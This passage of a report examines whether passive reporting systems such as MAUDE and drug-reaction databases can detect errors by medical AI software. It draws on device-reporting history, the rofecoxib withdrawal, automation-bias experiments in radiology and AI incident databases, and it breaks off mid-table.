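Staff had not considered 46% of the missed events to be harm, and for another 18%, capturing the event was not standard practice. Even when hospitals captured an event, they often did not report it externally. In the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025), 15 of the captured events met federal or state reporting requirements, and hospitals had reported five of them. Some hospitals wrongly believed that an infection didn't meet the official criteria. Others couldn't say whether anyone had sent a report.

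### Device problems that staff already knew about

An older study of medical devices gives the strongest evidence that filing and forwarding can fail. In the mid-1980s the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's watchdog, now called the Government Accountability Office, asked a national sample of community hospitals about ten types of device, including infusion pumps, heart valves and anaesthesia machines. Staff described the most significant problem they had in 1984. Investigators then followed each report from the hospital to the manufacturer and on to the FDA.

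Chelimsky (1987) told Congress in *Medical Devices* that hospitals had reported 51% of an estimated 1,175 device problems to someone outside the hospital. Manufacturers had only 12% in their central files, and fewer than 1% had reached the FDA. The study began with problems that staff could describe, so none of this loss came from a failure to notice them.

Many of the causes were practical. Hospitals made 83% of their outside reports orally. More than half of the reports to manufacturers went only to regional offices, which may not have passed them on. GAO's *Medical Devices* (1986) found that 53% of the health professionals surveyed didn't know about the FDA's reporting system. Clearer instructions and a direct route to the agency could have helped with all of these.

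Hospitals' reasons for reporting also had little to do with safety. They were nearly twice as likely to report a problem if a warranty, service contract or exchange agreement covered the device, and less likely to report it if it had injured a patient. A radiologist who finds that software missed a tumour has no broken part to return, so this incentive to report is weaker.

Manufacturers' legal duty to report to the FDA took effect in December 1984, but it had limited effect at first. GAO's *Medical Devices* (1989) found that only about a quarter of the manufacturers that the FDA expected to report did so in any given year. Another GAO study from that period, *Examination of Selected Medical Device Recall Cases*, found no associated report for almost half of the most serious recalls. Researchers found a similar gap for AI-enabled devices, with no MAUDE report for about two-thirds of recalled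 products. This gap therefore continues an old pattern, even if hidden errors make it worse.

After Congress strengthened the device reporting law in 1990, manufacturers' reports rose almost fourfold. But GAO's *Medical Device Reporting* (1997) concluded that the system still wasn't giving early warning, because the FDA did not systematically ensure that reported problems received prompt attention. A regulator that wants more reports also needs enough staff to read them and act on them.

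### Why these percentages don't apply to algorithms

The reporting rates for drug reactions (about 6%) and harm in hospitals (14%) do not necessarily apply to algorithm errors, because each rate depends on the list of events that researchers compared with the reports. GAO's list contained problems that staff remembered. The Inspector General's contained harm that trained reviewers could see in medical records, and the drug studies' lists contained reactions that researchers found by searching for them. An algorithm's silent failures would be missing from all three kinds of list as well as from the reports.

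The Inspector General's method shows how this happens. A case went to the physicians in the 2012 study only if the patient had a diagnosis that wasn't present on admission, a nurse found signs of possible harm in the records, or the patient returned to hospital within 30 days. Suppose a patient in the study had a missed lung tumour like the one in the opening case. The tumour would have been present on admission, the notes would have described the scan as clear, and the patient might have felt well for another year. The reviewers would have had no reason to look at the image again, so the miss would not have counted as an unreported event.

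Caught errors would be missing too, because the reviewers were counting harm.

The measured reporting rate depends on which list of events the reports are compared with. Suppose an algorithm misses 1,000 tumours, reviewers can identify 100 of the misses from medical records, and clinicians report six of those 100. The reporting rate is 6% when measured against the reviewers' list, but that list leaves out the other 900 misses.

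| | Before a reporting campaign | After reports triple |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 6 | 18 |
| Unreported share of the 100 misses reviewers found | 94% | 82% |
| Unreported share of all 1,000 misses | 99.4% | 98.2% |

At least 98% of the misses would remain unreported after the campaign. The reviewers could not know this, because their records do not include the other 900, so the campaign would look like a clear success when measured against their list.

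The drug and hospital rates can't safely serve as a minimum for algorithms either. Clinicians might be far more likely to report a frozen screen than a drug reaction, but far less likely to report a missed tumour. To estimate how often missed tumours are reported, researchers would first need independent ground truth about which patients had tumours.

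## Can reports reveal a rise in a common outcome?

Clinicians report only about 6% of the drug reactions that researchers find, yet regulators still learn of some dangerous drugs from these reports. Reporting works best when a reaction is rare and comes soon after a dose. Suppose a new antibiotic makes a few patients' skin blister and peel within days. Very few things cause this, so a doctor who sees it will probably suspect the drug the patient has just started. If 300 patients have the reaction and doctors report only 18 of them, that is still enough for the regulator to know that the antibiotic deserves investigation, because it would otherwise almost never hear of this reaction.

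Heart attacks are common in older people whatever drugs they take, so a doctor has little reason to suspect a painkiller when a patient has one. A condition's background rate is its frequency among people who don't use the product, and a high rate can hide many extra cases. In a 2010 progress report, the FDA gave heart attacks and fractures as examples of common events that tend not to reach it through passive reporting.

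### Comparing one drug's reports with all the others

Disproportionality analysis is meant to get around the missing denominator by testing whether a reaction makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug. A standard measure is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), which Evans, Waller and Davis (2001) developed in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* with reports from the UK's Yellow Card scheme. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) originally used the PRR to screen its own database.

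The calculation needs four counts:

| | Reports of this reaction | Reports of other reactions only |
|---|---|---|
| This drug | a | b |
| All other drugs | c | d |

PRR = [a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)]

The numerator is the share of this drug's reports that mention the reaction, and the denominator is the same share for all other drugs. A PRR of 1 means the reaction is as common among this drug's reports as among the rest.

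The two drugs below are invented. Drug A causes a rare skin reaction, while drug B raises the number of heart attacks by 20%.

| | Drug A, skin reaction | Drug B, heart attack |
|---|---|---|
| a: this drug, this reaction | 20 | 12 |
| b: this drug, other reactions | 980 | 988 |
| c: other drugs, this reaction | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| d: other drugs, other reactions | 999,000 | 990,000 |
| Share of this drug's reports | 2% | 1.2% |
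| Share of other drugs' reports | 0.1% | 1% |
| **PRR** | **20** | **1.2** |

If doctors report 6% of the skin reactions, drug A has harmed about 330 people. Suppose drug B has a million users, of whom 10,000 would have had a heart attack anyway. The drug causes another 2,000 heart attacks, so it has harmed about six times as many people as drug A. But doctors report only one heart attack in 1,000 because they seldom suspect the drug, so the regulator receives 12 reports instead of 10. Chance alone would produce 12 or more about 30% of the time, so the reports give the regulator little reason to suspect drug B.

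More reporting would help only a little. If doctors filed ten times as many reports about every drug and every reaction, drug B would have 120 reports of heart attacks among 10,000, and its PRR would still be 1.2. Chance would be a less likely explanation for the raised ratio, but drug B's users might still be older than other patients.

The PRR also depends on what else people complain about. If another thousand patients reported that drug A made them feel sick, skin reactions would fall from 2% of its reports to 1%. The PRR would drop from 20 to 10, although the drug would be no safer.

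### Publicity and time on the market

Publicity can raise the PRR without any change in risk. Suppose newspapers report that drug B may cause heart attacks, and doctors start to report one in 100 heart attacks among its users instead of one in 1,000. The 12 reports become 120, and the PRR rises from 1.2 to 10.8. A harmless drug with the same publicity would get a PRR of about 9.

Time on the market can distort the comparison in either direction. Doctors may pay more attention to a new drug and report more of its problems. But harm that takes a year to develop can't yet appear in reports on a drug released six months ago. Meanwhile, reports of immediate side effects accumulate, so any delayed reaction will make up a smaller share of the reports when it does appear.

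### The rofecoxib case

Rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx, raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes, which are common conditions. Regulators in the United States and Europe approved it in 1999, and more than 80 million people took it before Merck withdrew it on 30 September 2004 because of this risk.

An early warning came from a clinical trial called VIGOR, which compared rofecoxib with an older painkiller, naproxen. The FDA received the results in June 2000. Heart attacks had occurred in 0.5% of the patients on rofecoxib and 0.1% of those on naproxen, but the difference was first attributed to naproxen protecting the heart. *Still feeling the Vioxx pain*, in The Pharmaceutical Journal, reports that the published paper was found in December 2005 to have left out three heart attacks in the rofecoxib group.

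*Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (2004) later combined 18 trials to see what anyone could have known at the time. By the end of 2000, these trials had recorded 52 heart attacks among 20,742 patients, and the risk on rofecoxib was 2.3 times as high as on the alternatives (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 4.33). There was little evidence that the result depended on whether rofecoxib was compared with naproxen, another painkiller or a placebo. Separate observational studies suggested that naproxen protected the heart only slightly, too little to explain the VIGOR result. The paper concluded that rofecoxib should have been withdrawn several years earlier.

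Rofecoxib's label gained a warning in April 2002, but the drug stayed on sale until another trial, APPROVe, tested whether it could prevent bowel polyps. *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib in a colorectal adenoma chemoprevention trial*, by Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, reports that 46 of 1,287 patients on rofecoxib had a heart attack, stroke or other clotting event, compared with 26 of 1,299 on placebo. Allowing for the time each patient was followed, the risk was 1.92 times as high with rofecoxib (1.19 to 3.11). The difference became apparent only after 18 months of treatment.

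A doctor in ordinary practice could hardly have noticed that difference. At the rates in APPROVe, 100 patients taking rofecoxib for a year would have 1.5 such events on average, compared with about 0.8 on placebo.

Cohort data supported the same conclusion. *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death* (2005) examined 8,143 cases of serious heart disease among people who had taken this type of painkiller, using the records of Kaiser Permanente, a large Californian health system. The odds of serious heart disease were 1.59 times as high with rofecoxib as with celecoxib, a similar drug, and 3.58 times as high when the rofecoxib dose was above 25 mg a day. Naproxen showed no protective effect. The investigators could make these comparisons because the records included people who had not had heart attacks.

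### What the reports contained

Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018), in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, reconstructed how evidence linking rofecoxib to heart attacks built up in the World Health Organization's database of drug reaction reports. They used a more cautious measure related to the PRR, and rofecoxib crossed its threshold of 2 only in the last quarter of 2004, just after the drug was withdrawn. About 93% of the 2,422 heart attack reports the database eventually held concerned events that happened before the withdrawal but were reported only after the risk became public. Patadia and colleagues suggest that doctors may have felt more confident reporting once regulators had acted, and that lawsuits may also have prompted reports.

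The search found no report of a heart attack with rofecoxib before the end of 2003, but that late date probably makes passive reporting look worse than it was. The search covered acute heart attacks, silent heart attacks and certain signs on an electrocardiogram, but not the plain term "myocardial infarction". In the same database, heart attacks were already over-represented among rofecoxib's reports in 2001.

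Reports from other countries conflicted. In France, serious clotting events made up a disproportionate share of rofecoxib's reports for 2001, with an odds ratio of 4.2. But that figure groups events by when they happened and includes reports that arrived as late as 2006, so publicity after the withdrawal may have contributed to it. The database was also small, with only 27 such reports for rofecoxib in more than six years. British reports showed no clear excess. Canada had 68 reports of suspected heart and stroke problems for rofecoxib and 70 for celecoxib, and many of the patients had other conditions that could explain the problems. Some of these reports might have given a regulator reason to investigate, but they could not have established the risk.

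After rofecoxib was withdrawn, the reports greatly exaggerated its cardiovascular risk. *Identification of drug-related cardiovascular risks* analysed the FDA's drug reports from 2004 to 2024 and gave rofecoxib a PRR of 10.36 for cardiovascular problems, more than five times the relative risk in APPROVe. Its figures imply that about 87% of rofecoxib reports concerned such problems, compared with about 8% for other drugs. The paper presents the high score as evidence that its method works. However, the data begin in the year of the withdrawal, and a high score was expected after so much publicity, so the result doesn't show that the method would have given a warning in time.

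### Looking in health records instead

Health records might have given an earlier warning. Patadia and colleagues also examined records covering about 30 million people in four European countries. A strong association between rofecoxib and heart attacks appeared in the records for the third quarter of 2000, about four years before their signal in the reports. The estimated risk was 4.5 times as high as for people not taking the drug, a much larger increase than in APPROVe. Their method did not adjust for other differences between patients, so some of the excess may reflect who was prescribed the drug.

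Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026), in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, used British general practitioners' records to study patients who had had a heart attack, a stroke or heart failure. They compared each patient's use of rofecoxib in the three months before the event with the same patient's use in earlier periods. This method detected a signal with data from the drug's first two years on sale, while a comparison with similar patients who had not had such an event needed three years of data. The faster method may have exaggerated the risk. Prescriptions of a new drug rise after its launch, so patients are more likely to be taking it in the later period whether or not it harms them.

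Both groups of researchers knew which drug and which harm to look for. A regulator in 2001 would have had to find the same pattern among many drugs and conditions, with more chances for a false alarm. Records can also omit the detail needed to find a pattern. *Annotation analysis for testing drug safety signals using unstructured clinical notes* found a clear association between rofecoxib and heart attacks in the text of doctors' notes, but no significant association in the same patients' diagnosis codes.

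The withdrawal prompted a debate about how to monitor drugs already on sale, and in 2007 Congress required the FDA to set up active surveillance using existing health data. The agency launched the Sentinel Initiative the following year. According to the initiative's timeline, the pilot had data on 100 million people by 2011, and the full system began operating in 2016.

Sentinel lets the FDA query medical records without collecting them in one place. The agency sends its question to a coordinating centre, which writes a program to answer it. Insurers and health systems run the program on their own records, which are all in the same format, and send back summary results. The records show how many people took a drug and what happened to similar people who didn't, so the FDA can compare the rate of an outcome among the drug's users with a background rate.

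The FDA describes Sentinel as a complement to reporting, and some of the questions Sentinel investigates come from reports. According to minutes of a meeting between the FDA and the drug industry, Sentinel's work contributed to 12 labelling changes and one product withdrawal. But its main analysis system was insufficient for 197 (60%) of 330 safety concerns that the FDA raised between 2016 and 2021, according to a review cited in a presentation by the Sentinel System (2024). The reason was often that the records lacked clinical detail.

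An insurer's records usually show that a pharmacy dispensed a drug, but they may not show that an algorithm analysed a scan, let alone which version. Without that information, researchers can't compare patients whose scans the algorithm analysed with those whose scans it didn't.

### Missed diagnoses have a high background rate

Doctors missed tumours long before they used algorithms. In the study of a million mammography examinations described earlier, 23% of the cancers were found only after a clear result, and the software did not affect those results because it analysed the images retrospectively. A doctor who diagnoses a cancer after a clear result has many explanations to consider before suspecting software.

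Suppose radiologists at a group of hospitals miss 20 of every 100 lung tumours. They then start using an algorithm that sometimes falsely reassures them, and they miss 24. Like the other 20, each of the four extra patients is diagnosed late after a scan that was read as clear. The algorithm makes a common outcome more frequent, as rofecoxib did with heart attacks, so it is more like rofecoxib than like the antibiotic that makes skin peel.

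A missed tumour is easier to attribute to an algorithm than a heart attack was to rofecoxib, once somebody has the scan and knows that software analysed it. An expert can look at the old scan again and see whether the algorithm missed a visible tumour, while no examination of a single heart attack could show that the drug had caused it. Reviewing the scan still doesn't show whether the algorithm increased the total number of misses, because the radiologist might have missed that tumour without it.

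Disproportionality analysis would have trouble with such an algorithm even if people reported its misses, because the most obvious category for them already has so many entries. openFDA, the agency's public data service, counts how often each type of device problem appears in reports. "Incorrect, Inadequate or Imprecise Result or Readings" was the most common in reports received from 7 June to 5 October 2026, with 250,506 entries. The next most common, with 162,212, was the failure of an implant to bond with bone. "Computer Software Problem" had 10,231.

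CISMeF's *Incorrect, Inadequate or Imprecise Result or Readings*, an entry in a French medical terminology catalogue, gives the FDA definition of the top category, which covers any result that doesn't meet the device's performance specifications. A falsely high blood sugar reading can therefore share a category with a missed tumour. Diabetes devices may account for much of this category, since Chen (2026) calculates that they were involved in more than half of all MAUDE reports from 2020 to 2025.

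The more common a category is in other products' reports, the lower the maximum PRR. If 20% of other devices' reports were in this category, the PRR for a tumour detector could not exceed 5, even if every report about the detector described a wrong result. For drug A's skin reaction, which makes up 0.1% of other drugs' reports, the limit would be 1,000.

An analyst could leave out glucose monitors and compare the detector only with other diagnostic software. But most complaints about such software may concern wrong results. Suppose wrong results account for 80% of the reports about every product, and then the number of these reports doubles for one detector. Their share of that detector's reports would rise only from 80% to 89%, giving a PRR of 1.1. The PRR can show that different products draw different kinds of complaints, but it is a poor way to find the worst product when they all fail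 in the same way.

### Errors that point to the software

Some algorithm errors are conspicuous, like the skin reaction. When Sonio Detect, the pregnancy ultrasound program in the Reuters investigation, allegedly labelled fetal structures as the wrong body parts, the user had good reason to blame the software. A report of gallstones in a patient whose gallbladder had been removed would be a similarly obvious error.

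Very few reports of such an error could be enough. Suppose an ultrasound program has only ten reports and four describe wrong anatomical labels, while the same error appears in 20 of 10,000 reports about other imaging software. The PRR is 40% divided by 0.2%, or 200. Four reports are little to base a statistic on, but they would justify asking the manufacturer to test the labels, and the manufacturer could probably reproduce the fault on stored images.

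The FDA might still overlook the pattern if it relied on problem codes. None of the 100 most common codes in openFDA's count is specific to mislabelled anatomy, so all four reports could end up among the 250,506 reports of incorrect results. A person or a text-search program would have to find the pattern in the written accounts. A more specific code would make it easier to find.

Missed tumours are common, but reports of them can still reveal a software fault if the cases share something unusual. Suppose an update makes a detector ignore any scan stored upside down. If reports from five hospitals all mentioned upside-down scans, they would point strongly to the software. But each hospital would first have to discover that it had missed a tumour, and then notice how the scan was stored.

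## Can users notice an algorithm's errors?

The main objection to relying on users' reports is that a clinician misled by an algorithm's error usually doesn't know about it at the moment of use, and so can't report it then.

The objection matters less if wrong outputs rarely mislead users. If radiologists caught nine in ten of a detector's misses, the manufacturer could learn most of what it needed from their reports. Experiments can measure the share of errors that users catch, because the researchers know which outputs are wrong.

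### Mammograms with wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

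| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the ratings wrong.

These percentages probably don't carry over to a hospital. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinicians' diagnoses, points out that the AI system was simulated, that products in clinical use make far fewer errors than 12 in 40, and that no patient's care depended on the answers. But a lower error rate wouldn't necessarily protect patients, since a radiologist who hasn't seen a mistake for weeks has less reason to check. The percentages also don't show how the radiologists would have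 rated the same 12 images without a suggestion.

A later experiment is closer to the opening case, because it used a real product that had missed cancers. Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham asked ten mammography readers to interpret 60 cases unaided and then, six weeks later, with commercial software that marks suspicious areas. The software had missed a cancer in 14 of the cases. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a trade press report from July 2026, the median reader found 71% of these cancers unaided but only 39% with the software. Eye tracking showed that readers also made slightly fewer and shorter fixations on the images from these cases with the software.

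False alarms did not have the same effect. When the software marked something harmless, readers correctly cleared 39% of cases with its help, up from 21% without it. A mark gives the reader a specific spot to examine and dismiss, but nothing draws attention to a tumour the software missed.

Readers still caught 39% of the software's misses, far more than the 5% in the invented example of 1,000 missed findings. If that share held in practice, radiologists would catch about 390 of every 1,000 misses while reading the scans, and a quick reporting channel could collect reports of many of them. Radiologists would overlook the other 610, including about 320 that they would have found without the software.

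The 39% figure is probably too high for ordinary screening. Two-thirds of the test cases were cancers, so the readers had good reason to keep looking. In a Swedish trial that Sánchez describes, standard screening found cancer in only five of every 1,000 women. Radiologists are also more likely to catch the software's misses when the tumours are conspicuous. If a fault mainly affected faint tumours, reports could make it look as if the software mostly missed obvious ones.

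### Randomised trials of wrong advice

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) found a smaller effect among 259 clinicians in nine US states. The clinicians read case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. On decisions where the AI's prediction was wrong, they were right 50% of the time after seeing it, compared with 62% for clinicians working alone.

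The wrong predictions therefore reduced accuracy by 12 percentage points, but clinicians would have got 38% of these decisions wrong even without them. Automation bias is only part of the reason errors go unnoticed. Often a clinician agrees with a wrong output because they would have made the same mistake themselves, so they would see nothing to report even if they had no automation bias.

Jabbour and colleagues also tested a remedy. For a randomly chosen group, they replaced the wrong predictions with a message that the model deferred to the clinician. Accuracy recovered only partly, to 55%. Unnecessary treatment fell back to the unaided level, but clinicians withheld a needed treatment 42% of the time, about as often as with the wrong predictions (41%) and more often than when they worked alone (31%). Some may have taken the missing prediction to mean that the condition was absent. The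 researchers decided which predictions to hide by using the known diagnoses, which a real product wouldn't have.

The format of the advice can also affect whether users notice errors. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases either without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. When the top diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw a ranked list of five gave that same diagnosis in 63% to 80% of cases. The figure was 25% to 31% for those who saw a single diagnosis and 30% for those who saw step-by-step reasoning.

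Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify the model's errors. Overall accuracy was highest with this format, 12 percentage points higher than without AI. But when the model was wrong, radiologists followed the step-by-step version about as often as the single diagnosis, so the evidence supports an advantage in spotting errors only over the ranked list. Even that is uncertain, because GPT-4 was wrong on only four to seven cases in each format, and not always the same ones.

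Training doesn't eliminate the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan of 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. For half of them, the researchers inserted errors into ChatGPT's advice on three of six cases. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received the original advice. Consulting the advice was optional, but about 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Sánchez notes that the trial had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the bias without removing it.

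In one small study, experience seemed to protect readers fully against an algorithm's false alarms. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* examined how nine readers responded when software falsely marked an aneurysm on a brain scan. Inexperienced readers rated the scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the software but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without it. Because this result concerns false alarms, it doesn't show that experience protects against an algorithm's misses.

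Clinicians can also doubt a wrong output and accept it anyway. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, participants trusted wrong recommendations less than correct ones on average but still accepted half of the wrong ones. Asking clinicians to report doubts as well as known errors might capture some of these cases.

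### Rare errors and mistaken overrides

An algorithm that is rarely wrong misleads fewer users. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings (2.3%). In 12 of those 120 readings, accuracy fell because the reader adopted the AI's mistake. Readers did not necessarily catch the other 108 errors, because adopting a mistake would not lower the accuracy of a reader who would have been wrong without the AI.

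There is less evidence from real clinics. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no sign in doctors' notes that they had copied a chatbot's assessments, but the analysis didn't test how doctors responded when an assessment was wrong.

Some clinicians trust algorithms too little. Medical Economics describes "algorithm aversion", a tendency, strongest among highly trained experts, to override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate. This is a problem for a hospital that hopes to find the software's errors by collecting all of its clinicians' overrides.

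Suppose the software produces 1,000 outputs and 23 are wrong, about the rate in the pathology trial. If clinicians override 70% of the wrong outputs and 10% of the right ones, roughly as the radiologists did with GPT-4's single diagnoses, they will override 16 wrong outputs and 98 right ones. Only about one override in seven would point to a real error, and someone would have to establish each patient's actual condition to identify those overrides.

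Experts can't always tell whether an algorithm's output is wrong. For *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026), one radiologist and two trainees reviewed 50 knee X-rays from a public collection that already had labels for arthritis. They judged 23 too uncertain to classify either way. The choice of labels also affected the result of an experiment with 51 high-school students. By the original labels, AI assistance raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%. On the 27 images that the panel could classify, the gain was smaller and not statistically significant.

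### Why the right answer may never arrive

Patients whom an algorithm has cleared often have no further tests, a problem known as partial verification. *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases* examines a system in which ophthalmologists review only the eye images that software has flagged, so no later reader in that system can catch a case the software missed. A more cautious threshold recovered some of the lost sensitivity for diabetic eye disease with little extra work. For age-related macular degeneration it recovered little, despite a much larger increase in the number of images to review.

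Checking only some of an algorithm's results can make it look much better than it is. Suppose 100 patients at a clinic have an eye disease, and the software flags 80 of them and clears the other 20. Specialists examine everyone the software flagged. About 5% of the cleared patients have an eye examination for another reason, which reveals one of the 20 missed cases. The clinic now knows of 81 patients with the disease, 80 of whom the software flagged, so the software appears to find 99% of cases when it finds 80%. Staff would also see every false alarm, so their complaints would mostly be about false alarms.

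If a doctor at another hospital discovers the missed cancer years later, that doctor may not know that an algorithm was involved, and the radiologist who does know may never hear about the cancer. By then the manufacturer may have replaced that version of the software.

Treatment can erase the evidence of an algorithm's errors. Suppose software warns that 100 patients are about to develop sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Without treatment, 40 of them would. Doctors give all 100 antibiotics, which prevent 30 of the 40 cases, and the other ten patients become seriously ill.

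An auditor who looks only at what happened might conclude that the warnings about all 90 patients who stayed well were false, when only 60 were. A doctor on the ward could make the opposite mistake and believe that the warnings had saved all 90. An algorithm that warned about far too many people could then gain a reputation for saving lives. Neither the auditor nor the doctor can tell which 60 patients were never in danger, so nobody can report a particular false warning.

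### Losing the skill to check

Clinicians may also become worse at recognising errors if software does much of the work for them. Sánchez found only one study with direct evidence of this. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues examined four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. They compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before its introduction with those performed without it in the three months after. The 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 procedures after.

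Medical Economics treats this as a documented loss of skill. Sánchez considers it only an early signal, because the study was not randomised and covered short periods in a single country, and its result could reflect seasonal changes or a different mix of patients. For example, if doctors chose to use the AI for patients more likely to have adenomas, the procedures without AI would have had fewer adenomas to find. The association remained after statistical adjustment, but adjustment may not have removed all such differences.

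The study also measured how well doctors worked when the AI was off. To notice an AI's error, a doctor has to spot an adenoma that the software misses while running, and this skill may not decline along with the ability to work without the AI.

*What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) similarly warns that pathologists who leave routine analysis of blood and marrow smears to software may lose the trained eye they need to recognise its mistakes. If that happened, they would report fewer errors, and a regulator could mistake the decline for an improvement in the software.

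### Errors that come to light later

Defenders of passive reporting can reasonably answer much of this criticism by pointing out that errors can be discovered later. A radiologist misled by the software in January may learn in December that the patient has cancer, and can report the error then. A second reader, the patient, or a doctor who compares the old scan with a new one can also report it.

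Second readers are the quickest of these safeguards, but they may be less effective when the first reader is an algorithm. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, radiologists and the AI found similar shares of the cancers as first readers, 84.3% and 83.6%. A second reader, who made the final decision, raised sensitivity by about six percentage points, to 90.7%, when the first reader was a radiologist, but by less than two points, to 85.2%, when it was the AI. Second readers may have deferred to the AI, or the AI may have produced more false alarms and second readers dismissed some real cancers along with them.

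A later scan revealed the HeartFlow false negative described earlier. Patients have also begun to take legal action. Sánchez cites a September 2026 opinion article which says that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against England's health service, has received its first claims that identify AI as a possible factor. These claims show that suspicion can arise long after the clinician has accepted an output, though they don't establish that the AI was at fault.

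Errors discovered later could add many to the number that radiologists catch at once. Suppose half of the 610 misses that radiologists would overlook in the earlier example come to light when the patient becomes ill. Of these 305 misses, 61 would be available to report if doctors traced one in five to the algorithm, and 244 if they traced four in five. Many of these patients would already have suffered from the delay, but reports about them could still protect others.

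### What a hospital would have to record

To trace a late discovery back to the algorithm, an investigator needs to know what the software did with the original scan. Running the current version on the old image won't answer that, because an update may have changed the result. The hospital would have to record several things at the time:

- **The output**, including scores too low to display. The software in Chen's mammography study showed only areas that scored at least 10 out of 100, so a tumour with a score of 9 would have looked the same to the reader as one with a score of 0.
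- **The software version and settings**, such as the threshold for displaying a mark.
- **The images** that the software analysed.
- **The user's action**, ideally with the user's opinion before seeing the output as well as the final decision.

In the opening case, the patient's tumour might be discovered a year later. The hospital could then use the record to distinguish between possible explanations. Without the record, it would have only a signed report that the scan was clear, which is consistent with all of them.

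| What the record shows | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The software marked the tumour and the radiologist dismissed the mark | The radiologist made the error |
| The software marked nothing, and the radiologist first suspected a tumour but then called the scan clear | The software's miss probably misled the radiologist |
| The software marked nothing, and the radiologist had already judged the scan clear | Both missed the tumour independently |
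| The software never received the relevant images | The fault lies in the data transfer or the hospital's set-up |

This kind of record is technically feasible. Baltay and colleagues' software stored each student's first diagnosis and level of confidence, the AI's prediction and the final decision. Hospital systems already log some of what users do with AI. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) used such logs and found that 75 health professionals in New York had used 19.4% of their AI-drafted replies to patients.

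However, asking for a first opinion takes time and may make the algorithm's suggestions less helpful. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy more when physicians saw them before forming their own hypotheses. A hospital could limit these drawbacks by asking for first opinions on only a sample of scans, but it would then be unable to distinguish the second and third explanations for the other scans.

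The record also has to reach whoever discovers the error. A log that stays at the first hospital is of little use to a doctor elsewhere who doesn't know it exists. A line in the radiology report giving the software's name, version and findings could solve this. The doctor who later diagnoses the cancer would then have a reason to suspect the algorithm and know which hospital to ask for the full log.

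Clinicians may not welcome such a log. Sánchez warns that a doctor could be liable for following a wrong recommendation or for rejecting a correct one, and the log could become evidence in either case. A confidential reporting channel could withhold the doctor's name from the regulator, but it might not keep the hospital's own records out of a lawsuit.

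## Do AI incident databases capture failures without visible harm?

An algorithm's error can become public even if nobody reports it to the FDA, because a patient may sue, a journalist may investigate, or a researcher may publish an audit. Several public databases collect such accounts for all kinds of AI, including chatbots and other software that the device rules don't cover. They could therefore contain errors missing from MAUDE.

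### Where the entries come from

Sean McGregor, a machine learning researcher, started the AI Incident Database (AIID) as a spreadsheet in 2018. The non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative now runs it. Anyone can submit a published account of an incident, and human editors decide whether to include it. By mid-November 2026, entry numbers in the AIID had reached 1,828. There are many more source documents than entries, because editors group all accounts of one event together. *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026) gave the number of documents as 6,173 in May.

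Most of these documents are news articles, but editors also use court filings and organisations' own notices. One recent entry relies on an announcement by the Japanese city of Toyooka that a self-driving bus had hit a stone wall.

AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also takes submissions from the public. AIAAIC began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI, according to the OECD's *AIAAIC Repository*. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) analysed 202 of its cases and calls it the largest crowdsourced collection of AI incidents.

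The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has automated the work. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day and passes on the events that involve AI. Language models then sort these into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. In early December 2026, the monitor listed about 19,533 incidents and hazards.

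| Tracker | What counts as an incident | What else it accepts | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
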